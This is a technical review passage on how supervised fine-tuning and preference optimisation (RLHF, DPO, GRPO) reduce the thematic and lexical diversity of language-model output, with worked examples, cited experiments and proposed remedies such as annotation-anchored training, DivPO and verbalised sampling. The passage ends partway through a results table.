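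Choosing the best of several responses can consistently bias a dataset towards some topics, whereas drawing one at random only adds noise. Suppose a developer generates eight stories for each prompt, with the shares in the example, and a scoring model always ranks forest stories first. At least one of the eight will be a forest story 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.4⁸), so nearly every demonstration will be about the forest. When Amin and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring responses, the fine-tuned models earned the highest scores but had the least varied output and the worst fit to unseen responses.

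### Annotation-anchored training

If SFT copies unwanted topic shares along with wanted behaviour, it might be possible to block one and keep the other. Springer and colleagues attempted this with a method they call annotation-anchored training. They treat an answer as the result of two steps, a choice of meaning *z* (such as a topic, a place or a character) and the writing of text *y* about it. For a prompt *x*, ordinary SFT learns both steps from the demonstrations. Their method aims instead for

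*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *R*(*z* | *x*) *Q*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where the sum runs over possible meanings, *R* is the choice of meaning learned in pretraining, and *Q* is the way of writing learned from the demonstrations.

The method begins in pretraining. Springer and colleagues split each document into chunks and had a language model write a few tags for each one. For example, a passage from a novel received the topic "family relationships", the domain "literature" and the action "departure". They placed the tags before each chunk and trained the model on the combined text, so it learned to predict tags from the preceding text.

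For SFT, they inserted tags between each prompt and its response in the same way, but masked the tags so that errors in predicting them did not count towards the loss. The model learned to answer given the tags, with almost no training on which tags to choose. In 0.3% of examples, they unmasked the tag names, but not their values, to keep the format stable. When the finished model receives a prompt, it generates tags and then an answer that matches them, and the software discards the tags.

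Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch, with and without the method, and fine-tuned all of them on Tülu 3. The models with tags were trained on no more text in total than the others, because the tags replaced some of the documents. Each model then wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model gave every story one-word labels for eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. The diversity score was the average entropy of these labels.

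| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Ratio of the two losses in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 3.7 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 2.3 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 6.5 |

The headline sixfold reduction in diversity loss comes from the largest model, where entropy fell by 1.68 under ordinary SFT and by 0.26 under the new method. At the smaller sizes, the loss was about two to four times smaller with the new method. The size of the advantage may also depend on the judge. When GPT-5.4 labelled the 2.5-billion-parameter models' stories, the anchored model's lead was 0.71 rather than 1.42.

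The method had little effect on ability. The largest anchored model averaged 62.3% accuracy on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, and its ordinary counterpart averaged 62.4%. But the stories were not always coherent. One sample drifted from a rise in crime to a decline in medicine within a sentence. Some of the added variety may come from this incoherence, although the anchored models were more varied than the ordinary ones at similar levels of judged quality.

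When the anchored models answered without writing tags first, their diversity fell to roughly the level of ordinary SFT, for example to 7.01 in the largest model. The variety had come from the choice of tags, which SFT had barely changed. This is the most informative result about cause, because it suggests that ordinary SFT makes stories less varied mainly by changing which topics the model writes about, and that a model can learn to follow instructions without this change.

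The variety that any planning step might add is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Asking ordinary instruction-tuned models to brainstorm before writing made their output more diverse, but it was still much less diverse than the output of base models.

It is less clear whether the masking or the tagged pretraining was responsible. Springer and colleagues also applied the tagged form of SFT to models that had seen no tags in pretraining, and the models' outputs were little more varied than after ordinary SFT. They conclude that tagged pretraining is necessary, but they also left the tags unmasked in this test, so SFT could teach the models the narrow choice of topics directly. A model with tagged pretraining and unmasked SFT would separate the two causes, but they report no such model. The method also does not identify what was narrow about Tülu 3, because masking the tags would block a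 bias whether it came from the dataset's prompts, its authors or its selection of responses.

### The loss function

Other researchers attribute more of the problem to the loss function. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, attribute reduced variety in mathematical answers to cross-entropy, the standard SFT loss. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested its role by training six models on the same instruction dataset, Alpaca, with several losses. They measured the overlap in words and phrases among stories written for the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100.

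With the standard loss, overlap rose in five of the six models, including OLMo 2, where it went from 12.3 to 24.5. The exception was Qwen 3, whose earlier post-training led it to write out its reasoning even when asked for a story. With a new loss, TOFU, overlap in OLMo 2 was 11.9, and a judge model rated quality at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for the standard loss. The same data can therefore produce quite different amounts of variety depending on the loss, at least in wording.

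Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that the standard loss neglects rare patterns in the data and erases knowledge from pretraining. Their alternative, TOFU, gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts poorly and applies the loss to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. The sharpening alone would increase variety, because the model itself must be flatter than the data for the sharpened copy to match the data. In the story example, with a sharpening equivalent to a temperature of 0.5, the forest's share would settle at 43% instead of 60%. A gain in variety from such a loss therefore doesn't prove that the standard loss had made the model narrower than its examples. Testing that requires comparing the variety of a model trained with the standard loss to the variety of the examples.

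### Fine-tuning on varied human answers

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, made this comparison. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If answer *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, it is

*C*(*p*) = Σ *p*ᵢ²

The measure is the model's collision probability divided by the target data's. A ratio of 2 means the model's answers coincide twice as often as the target's, and a ratio below 1 means the model is too varied, or over-dispersed.

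A model trained on a small sample can give an answer too much or too little probability. Suppose two answers should each have a share of 50%, but half of all training runs produce a 70:30 split and the other half 30:70. The average over runs is correct, but in every run the collision probability, the chance that two sampled answers match, is 58% instead of 50%. Random error of this kind always makes a model look more repetitive. A systematic error can outweigh this effect if the model gives the common answers too little probability, as an untrained model does by spreading probability over the whole vocabulary.

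Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on human answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. Beyond roughly 3,000 training examples, all four stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from 1, as it did on one survey where Qwen3.5-2B rose to 2.2 before recovering.

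This result fits the evidence from Springer and colleagues better than the paper's title suggests. In both cases the model moved towards its training data. Tülu 3 was apparently less varied than the pretraining text, so SFT narrowed the stories. The surveys were more varied than most of the models' initial answers, so SFT broadened those answers. The surveys also contained many people's answers to the same question, rather than one response per prompt. Fine-tuning corrects a lack of variety only if the training data have the variety the developer wants.

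The evidence that fine-tuning corrects models that are too varied is weaker. In a second experiment, the same four models wrote Python programs for contest problems, and Skobelev and colleagues compared the programs' structure with that of accepted human solutions. Both Qwen models started out too varied, with median ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, and fine-tuning brought these to 0.92 and 1.00. But only 43% and 13.5% of their original outputs were valid Python, and the comparison left out the rest. Also, one of the two models wrote out its reasoning by default and the other did not.

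Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the divergence:

|*C*(*p*) − *C*(*q*)| ≤ √KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

A model that fits its target closely enough must therefore have nearly the right amount of variety. This guarantee is useful for a multiple-choice answer, where a divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1. But divergence adds up over the tokens of a longer text. At 0.01 per token, a 500-token story would have a total divergence of 5, which gives a bound of about 2.2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound doesn't constrain the variety of stories at that length.

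## How preference optimisation amplifies small advantages

A model trained to copy examples can become as narrow as those examples, but no narrower. Preference tuning can narrow it further, because it trains the model to score highly rather than to match a set of examples. If raters like one theme slightly more than the others, the model can score best by writing about that theme most of the time.

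### The objective and its optimum

Preference tuning starts from a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. A reward *R*(*y*) scores each possible response *y* to a prompt. In the original form of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a separate model that developers train on raters' choices between pairs of responses. Training then looks for the response probabilities π(*y*) that maximise

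*J*(π) = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference model. This penalty helps keep the text coherent and stops the model from exploiting errors in the reward. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

The solution is

π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and solve for the reward, which gives *R*(*y*) = β ln π*(*y*) − β ln π_ref(*y*) + β ln *Z*. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model's terms and leaves

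*J*(π) = β ln *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change *Z*, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum.

Suppose the reference model writes stories on five themes equally often, including lighthouses, and every lighthouse story earns a reward 0.2 higher than any other story. With β at 0.1, lighthouses get a weight of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.39, and each other theme gets a weight of 1. The lighthouse share is therefore 7.39/11.39, or 65%.

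| β | Lighthouse share | Share of each other theme | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 18% | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 15% | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 8.8% | 3.1 |
| 0.05 | 93% | 1.7% | 1.4 |
| 0.02 | 99.98% | 0.005% | 1.0 |

A reward gap of 0.2 is a weak preference. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ with probability σ(*R*(*y*₁) − *R*(*y*₂)), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*u*)). With a gap of 0.2, raters would choose the lighthouse story only 55% of the time. The optimum raises the odds of 55 to 45, about 1.22, to the power 1/β, which gives about 7.4 when β = 0.1 and about 55 when β = 0.05.

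Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Repeated tuning also compounds the effect. If a developer tunes the model at a β of 0.1, then tunes the result again with the same reward, using it as the new reference model, the lighthouse share reaches 93%, the same as after one round at 0.05. Chat models often go through several tuning stages, although these do not necessarily reward the same themes.

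A theme can become more common even when its stories are no better on average than those of other themes. The optimum weights a theme by the average of exp(*R*/β) over its stories, and the highest-scoring stories dominate this average. Two themes might start out equally common, with one theme's stories all scoring 0.5 and the other's scoring 0.4 or 0.6 equally often. At a β of 0.1, the second theme would end up with 61% of the stories.

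The other themes become rare but do not vanish. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference model could produce, and presents this as protection against mode collapse, in which output concentrates on one or a few of many acceptable answers. The protection is weak in practice. At a β of 0.02, each of the four other themes would appear about once in 22,000 stories, so a user would probably never see one.

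### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example in which 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer another. Maximising reward with no penalty would produce a model that always gives the first response. They call such extreme cases, in which a model virtually ignores a minority's preferences, "preference collapse". The penalty reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, the optimal model gives the first one 60% of the time at a β of 0.1 and 98% of the time at 0.01.

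The penalty also preserves the reference model's biases. Suppose raters like coffee and tea equally, but the reference model suggests coffee nine times out of ten. Even if the reward represents the raters perfectly, the optimal model suggests coffee nine times out of ten, whatever the value of β. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with another *f*-divergence doesn't eliminate this bias.

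They propose rewarding the model for the entropy of its own output instead of penalising its distance from the reference model. The optimum is then proportional to exp(*R*), which reproduces the raters' 51:49 split. For use on real text, they restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language. The divergence between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. This is a modest test, since the method is designed to reduce that divergence, and they did not measure its effect on themes. Matching the raters may also be the wrong goal for stories, because a 51:49 split measures which of two texts people prefer, not how often they would like to read each kind.

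### Direct preference optimisation

DPO has the same optimum but needs no separate reward model. The formula for π* implies that the difference in reward between two responses depends only on how far the optimal model has moved from the reference model on each, because β ln *Z* cancels. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry model and maximises the probability of the raters' actual choices. For a chosen response *y*_w and a rejected response *y*_l, the loss is

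*L* = −ln σ(β ln [π(*y*_w)/π_ref(*y*_w)] − β ln [π(*y*_l)/π_ref(*y*_l)])

averaged over all pairs. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, treat DPO as one of a family of methods that minimise some divergence between the trained model and this optimal one.

The equivalence holds if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough comparisons to cover every kind of response. Real datasets are finite, and the optimum amplifies chance imbalances in them along with the raters' preferences. If raters favour lighthouse stories 55% of the time, those stories will win at least seven of ten comparisons in about 27% of samples. A model that fitted a 7:3 record exactly at a β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a lighthouse by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, instead of the 7.4 that the 55% preference implies. If one side wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap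 between the two sides, and only the end of training limits the concentration. This can happen to individual texts in an ordinary dataset, where each pair usually has only one label.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so training can reduce the loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The probability then moves to texts outside the dataset, and the loss does not control which ones.

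Reinforcement learning departs from the formula in other ways. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't represent the ideal optimum and a reward that only separates valid answers from invalid ones. Training can then produce only imperfect models, and when β is small, even a small gain in validity outweighs a large loss of variety. At a β of 0.001, one percentage point of extra validity offsets an extra divergence of 10, which is roughly the divergence from keeping only one in 22,000 equally likely answers. The paper presents this collapse as a qualitative prediction.

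The software may not apply the intended penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined how training programs estimate the KL divergence from samples. One common estimate works correctly when subtracted from the reward. But when it is placed directly in the loss, its average gradient is zero, so on average the model trains as if there were no penalty. The version in GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, also gives a biased gradient. A published value of β therefore may not reflect how strongly the reference model restrained training.

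### The direction of the penalty

Many researchers attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the "reverse" divergence. It is large when the model produces text that is unlikely under the reference model, but it can stay small when the model abandons one of the reference model's themes. The "forward" divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), becomes very large if the model almost stops producing something that the reference model often writes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard account, in which the reverse divergence is "mode-seeking" and lets a model concentrate on one likely kind of answer.

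Some experiments support this. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 comparison of several divergences in DPO by Wang and colleagues (not the Wang of *AI Revealed Preferences*). Reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the least diversity, while forward KL gave the most diversity but somewhat lower accuracy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also reports better results with the reverse penalty in mathematics training, and suggests that the forward penalty kept entropy higher than was useful.

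GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute the standard account. They point out that it comes from cases where a simple distribution has to approximate a complicated one, whereas a language model is flexible enough to fit several peaks at once. What matters then is the shape of the optimum. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

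π(*y*) = β π_ref(*y*) / (Λ − *R*(*y*))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. This optimum can also be concentrated, as the five-theme example shows.

| β | Lighthouse share, reverse penalty | Lighthouse share, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 81% |
| 0.02 | 99.98% | 92% |

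*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a general limit for the forward case. All options except the best-rewarded one have a combined share of at most β times their combined share in the reference model, divided by the reward gap. In the example, this limit is 20% at a β of 0.05 and 8% at 0.02.

Both penalties therefore allow a single theme to dominate, but the choice between them still affects the rarest themes. As β shrinks, their share falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty and exponentially under the reverse penalty. At a β of 0.02, each of the other themes keeps about 2% of the stories under the forward penalty, about 400 times its share under the reverse penalty. This could explain why experiments find more diversity with the forward penalty.

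### Reward gaps, starting probabilities and the training process

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the concentration to three quantities: the reward gap, β and the reference model's probabilities. For any two responses under the usual penalty,

ln [π*(*y*₁)/π*(*y*₂)] = ln [π_ref(*y*₁)/π_ref(*y*₂)] + (*R*(*y*₁) − *R*(*y*₂))/β

At a β of 0.001, reportedly a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as one the reference model produces equally often. If the rewards are equal, the responses keep their original ratio at any value of β. A rarer theme therefore needs a higher reward to become as common as its alternative. If the reference model writes about lighthouses four times as often as about deserts, the reward for desert stories must be higher by β ln 4, or 0.14 at a β of 0.1.

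One experiment tested the case of equal rewards by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce a random number. Either "1" or "2" in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. In all but one run, across several values of β, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most of these runs settled on "1", which the base model already favoured.

This result shows that equal rewards don't preserve variety, but it doesn't fit the formula well. The optimum should keep the base model's ratio of ones to twos, so a model that began by producing both should have continued to do so. The formula also can't explain any run that settled on "2". Something in the training process must have widened the gap between the two answers.

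Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. The average reward Σ *pᵢrᵢ* multiplies each outcome's reward by its current probability, so common outcomes receive larger updates. In an idealised model with a separate score for every outcome, the probabilities change according to

d/d*t* ln(*pᵢ*/*pⱼ*) = *pᵢaᵢ* − *pⱼaⱼ*

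where *aᵢ*, the advantage, is the reward for outcome *i* minus the current average reward. Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage, but the more common one gains faster.

Suppose a model writes lighthouse stories 30% of the time, desert stories 20% and unusable text 50%. Any story earns a reward of 1, and unusable text earns 0. Solving the equation shows that when unusable text has fallen to 1%, lighthouse stories have risen to 82% and desert stories have fallen to 17%. The ratio of lighthouse to desert stories has risen from 1.5 to 4.8, even though both earn the same reward.

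Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling the collapse inevitable and independent of KL regularisation. As the unusable text disappears, the advantages of both themes approach zero and the drift slows. If every outcome had the same reward from the start, there would be no drift. A KL penalty also changes the objective to one with a single optimum, in which equally rewarded outcomes keep their original ratio. Their mechanism is therefore most relevant when the penalty is very weak, or when training stops before the penalty has corrected the drift.

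The correction divides each reward by the outcome's current frequency, which makes the final shares proportional to the rewards. If four other themes each earned a reward of 1.0 and lighthouses earned 1.2, lighthouses would get 23% of the stories. In a grid world with four equally good regions, standard GRPO concentrated on one region, while the corrected version found all four. The method needs a way to tell whether two outputs are the same outcome. This is easy for positions on a grid, but for stories somebody first has to decide what counts as the same theme.

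### Interventions on rewards and preference pairs

Experiments that change only one part of training can test these explanations. GX-Chen and colleagues changed the rewards by adding a bonus for good responses that the reference model rarely produces. The bonus is just large enough to make all good responses equally likely at the optimum. In the number task, many runs with this change produced ones and twos almost equally often.

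The results were weaker on open-ended requests, which were tested by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real user prompts with a reward model as the judge. Embedding diversity was 0.220 before training, 0.193 after GRPO, and 0.186 or 0.193 with the proposed method, depending on the direction of the penalty. The method increased the variety of wording, and with the forward penalty it raised the number of functionally distinct answers from 3.96 under GRPO to 4.62. Making individual texts equally likely doesn't make themes equally common, because some themes have many more good texts than others.

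Lanchantin and colleagues changed the preference pairs used in DPO but kept its loss. Standard DPO often pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, samples a pool of responses and forms a good group from those that score close to the best and a bad group from those that score close to the worst. It then uses the most unusual response in the good group as the chosen one and the most ordinary response in the bad group as the rejected one. Depending on the version, "unusual" means improbable under the model, made up of infrequent words, or rated as different by another language model.

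In the first test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked a Llama 3.1 chat model to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before further training, more than 10% of the people were called Astrid. Every output in the required format earned the same reward, so the model learned only to follow the format from the ordinary DPO pairs. The researchers generated 10,000 people with each model, counted the different names, cities and occupations separately, and divided each count by the number of valid outputs. The table gives the average of these three ratios, using the word-frequency version of DivPO.

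| Further training | Different values | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 46% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 20.4% | 99% |
| DPO, new pairs at each step | 8.5% | 100% |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 45.0% | 99% |
| DivPO, new pairs at each step | 54.1% | 100% |

The first row isn't comparable with the others, because the untrained model had fewer than half as many valid outputs and the share of different values tends to fall as a sample grows. The fall from 24.1% to 20.4% after DPO on fixed pairs is therefore not good evidence of narrowing, especially as the number of different values per attribute rose from about 1,100 to about 2,000.

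The gap between the two DPO rows is better evidence, because the sample sizes are almost equal. When the model generates new training pairs as it learns, any name that becomes common also becomes common among the chosen responses. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this loop as a known weakness of such training. In this experiment, as in the number task, the model narrows to fewer answers even though their rewards are equal, which the formula for the optimum doesn't predict. But the experiment is an extreme case, because it repeats a single prompt throughout training.

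DivPO's advantage over DPO shows that the loss function doesn't make narrowing unavoidable. Both used the same loss with a β of 0.1, but DivPO selected pairs differently and produced more than six times as many different values when the pairs were new at each step. The headline gain of 45.6% is in percentage points (54.1% minus 8.5%).

The other headline figure in "Diverse Preference Optimization" (DivPO) is a 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO, with a 6.4% drop in quality. It was measured on lists of five keywords for a story with a given title. The original Llama model then expanded each list into a one-paragraph story. At the same DivPO setting, these stories contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's keywords, and their quality score was about 2% lower. A more aggressive setting raised the gain to 30% and lowered quality by about 7%. The diversity measures count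 words rather than themes.

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) kept the preference pairs but weighted them differently. Their data came from a Reddit forum where several people write stories for the same prompt and other users vote on them. They calculated each story's deviation, which is its average distance from the other stories for that prompt. They then multiplied the DPO loss for each pair by the deviation of the chosen story, so an unusual story that readers liked counted for more than a typical one. The method needs at least three stories per prompt, because with only two, both have the same deviation.

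Chung and colleagues' best model, with 8 billion parameters, was about as diverse as the human stories and close in quality to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23% gain in diversity and a 5% drop in quality. When the prompt was a line addressed to a trembling new king, GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous rulers, while the modified model's stories included a dark fantasy about bear princes and a supernatural tale set underwater. Quality fell when the training data had too few stories per prompt, but they could fix this by adjusting the loss function or using better stories.

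The two experiments show that how preference data is chosen and weighted affects variety. They are weaker evidence about why ordinary chat models lack variety, because a method that favours unusual responses would increase variety whether preference tuning or earlier training had reduced it.

Both methods also protect only the kinds of variety they measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines two less obvious features of stories: the emotional arc and the type of opening. Both features became less varied even in models trained with diversity-preserving methods. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies preferences implicit in the reward. A slight preference for hopeful endings, for instance, would act like the 0.2 advantage of the lighthouse stories. Giving more weight to unusual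 stories would not offset this preference if those stories also ended hopefully.

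## Raters' preference for familiar text

Preference tuning can turn a small reward advantage into a dominant theme. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this advantage often comes from raters' typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text over equally good but less familiar text. People often like something more just because they have seen it before, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. They also tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. A reward model that predicted raters' preferences more accurately would still learn this bias.

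### Estimating the bias

Zhang and colleagues measure how typical a text is by the log-probability that a base model gives it, since pretraining teaches the model to give high probability to text that resembles its enormous training corpus. They then split the reward into two parts:

*R*(*y*) = *U*(*y*) + α ln π_ref(*y*)

Here *U* is the real quality of the response, π_ref is the base model and α is the strength of the bias. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good responses gets the higher reward.

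Estimating α requires pairs of equally good responses. Zhang and colleagues took these from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated each response's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They found 6,874 pairs with the same prompt and correctness rating, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to see whether the difference in log-probability per token predicted which response the raters found more helpful. A second analysis used all 28,283 pairs and included the difference in correctness as another predictor.

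| Base model | Pairs | α | Win rate of a response one standard deviation more typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 59% |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 64% |
| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 65% |

The standard errors are between 0.05 and 0.07, so all four estimates are clearly above zero. The full set has higher win rates despite its lower α because its responses vary more in typicality, which makes one standard deviation a larger gap.

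Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and counted how often five smaller base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred response than to the other one. They describe the rates as 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, but the 20 rates they plot range from 51.6% to 61.7%, and the lowest is within sampling error of 50%. This test is weaker than the first because it doesn't control for correctness.

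In one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave the ratings, so a human preference for familiar text can't directly explain them. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many teams new to preference tuning use AI feedback because collecting human data from scratch is difficult. An AI rater could have learned the same bias from human text or human ratings. The effect on the tuned model depends only on whether typical text earns more reward, whatever the reason.

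### How the bias sharpens a distribution

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum of preference tuning, π* ∝ π_ref exp(*R*/β), gives

π*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*U*(*y*)/β)

because exp((α/β) ln π_ref) is the same as π_ref to the power α/β. Among equally good responses, the second factor is constant. The tuned model's probabilities are then the base model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to add up to one.

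Suppose the base model gives four equally good answers to a request 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If α is twice β, the power is 3. The cubes of the four shares are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. Dividing each by their sum, 0.1, gives new shares of 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%.

| α/β | Power | Shares of the four answers | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 3.6 |
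| 1 | 2 | 53%, 30%, 13%, 3% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 64%, 27%, 8%, 1% | 2.4 |
| 5.7 | 6.7 | 87%, 13%, 0.8%, 0.01% | 1.5 |

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

The last row uses the Llama estimate of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, but it applies only to answers one token long. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas their formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a text of *L* tokens, their estimate therefore implies a power of 1 + α/(β*L*). At 200 tokens, the power is 1.03 instead of 6.7, or 3.85 with a much weaker penalty (a β of 0.001).

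A power of 1.03 can still matter for long texts, because their probabilities differ enormously. At a β of 0.1, the odds of a response relative to one that is one standard deviation less typical would rise by a factor of about 33 (1.42¹⁰, where 1.42 is the odds ratio corresponding to the 59% win rate). But two themes whose stories are equally typical per token would keep almost the same shares.

### What base-model likelihood measures

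A response can have a high log-probability for reasons other than familiarity. Grammatical, coherent and well-organised text is usually more probable than clumsy text, and raters have good reason to prefer it. Zhang and colleagues use the correctness rating as their measure of real quality, so any benefit from clarity or organisation counts towards α. Two responses with the same correctness rating may also differ slightly in accuracy.

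Length is another possible confounder. Later tokens tend to be easier to predict because the model has more context, which raises the average for longer responses. Raters often favour longer responses too. The regression has no term for length, so its estimate of the preference for typicality could include some of the preference for length.

If α partly measures real quality, preference tuning would still favour probable text, but some of the lost variety would be worse responses. The estimate also comes from a general collection of prompts, and α might be lower for stories, or even negative, if raters who want a conventional explanation of a tax form want a more surprising story.

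### Familiar topics and familiar wording

Thematic narrowing requires a preference for certain topics, which log-probability per token measures poorly. Suppose a base model writes about love 20 times as often as about lighthouses, and the wording is equally predictable once the topic is set. A love story's log-probability is then higher than a lighthouse story's by ln 20, or about 3.0, which is only 0.006 per token over a 500-token story. The odds ratios and coefficients for the matched HelpSteer pairs imply that log-probability per token has a standard deviation of about 0.6, a hundred times as large.

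With α at 0.57, the more common topic would therefore win 50.1% of comparisons between otherwise equal stories. Raters might care much more about topics than this, but the HelpSteer result can't show it, because wording accounts for nearly all the variation in the measure. A better test, which Zhang and colleagues did not run, would ask people to compare equally good stories in equally conventional prose on common and uncommon topics.

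The formula applies the power to the probability of each text rather than each topic, so even an uncommon topic gains if its stories are formulaic. Suppose 10% of a base model's stories are about lighthouses, in ten equally likely versions, and the other 90% are spread evenly over 1,000 versions. Each lighthouse story then has a probability of 1%, and each other story 0.09%. With a power of 3, lighthouse stories would rise from 10% to 93% of the total.

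### Themes that are rare in ordinary text

Typicality bias can plausibly explain why models often describe time as a river, since the metaphor is old and common. Lighthouse stories are harder to explain, since few ordinary stories are about lighthouses. Sharpening the base model's distribution should make the theme rarer, unless those few stories are unusually formulaic.

A theme could instead become common during SFT, before preference tuning begins. The derivation uses the base model both as the measure of familiarity and as the starting point for tuning, but preference tuning usually starts from the SFT model. With separate models, the optimum for equally good texts is

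π*(*y*) ∝ π_SFT(*y*) × π_base(*y*)^(α/β)

Suppose the SFT model writes about lighthouses 60% of the time and love 40% of the time, while the base model writes about love 20 times as often as lighthouses. If α is twice β and each theme counts as a single answer, the odds of a lighthouse story fall from 1.5 to 1.5/20², or 0.00375. Lighthouses would then appear in about 0.4% of stories, so a preference for familiar themes would nearly eliminate the unusual theme that SFT had introduced.

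Something else, such as the training examples, must therefore favour these themes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring pattern involving lighthouses and the name Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

### Verbalised sampling

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no further training, which they call verbalised sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. The user can also tell the model to sample from the full distribution, or to give only responses with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10.

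They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, but that the most typical reply depends on the request. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke. A request for five jokes gets a list of related jokes, which the method treats as equally likely. A request for jokes with their probabilities can get an approximation of the whole distribution that the base model learned.

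Their proof of the last claim assumes the important step. It sets the probabilities in the reply equal to those of the base model, which shows that a reply could represent the distribution, but not that a real model would write such a reply. One example is encouraging. Direct prompting for the name of a US state gave California 95% of the time and Texas nearly all the rest. With verbalised sampling, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote, averaged over ten trials, closely matched the frequencies of the state names in RedPajama, a public pretraining corpus, with a divergence of 0.12. The model might have reproduced a distribution from pretraining, but it could also have estimated the numbers from its general knowledge of which states are prominent.

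The main experiments covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 responses per prompt from each model, either one at a time or in groups of five. Their diversity score is the average embedding distance between responses, multiplied by 100. The table gives the average score across models.

| Task | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities | Share of the gain that the list achieves |
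|---|---|---|---|---|
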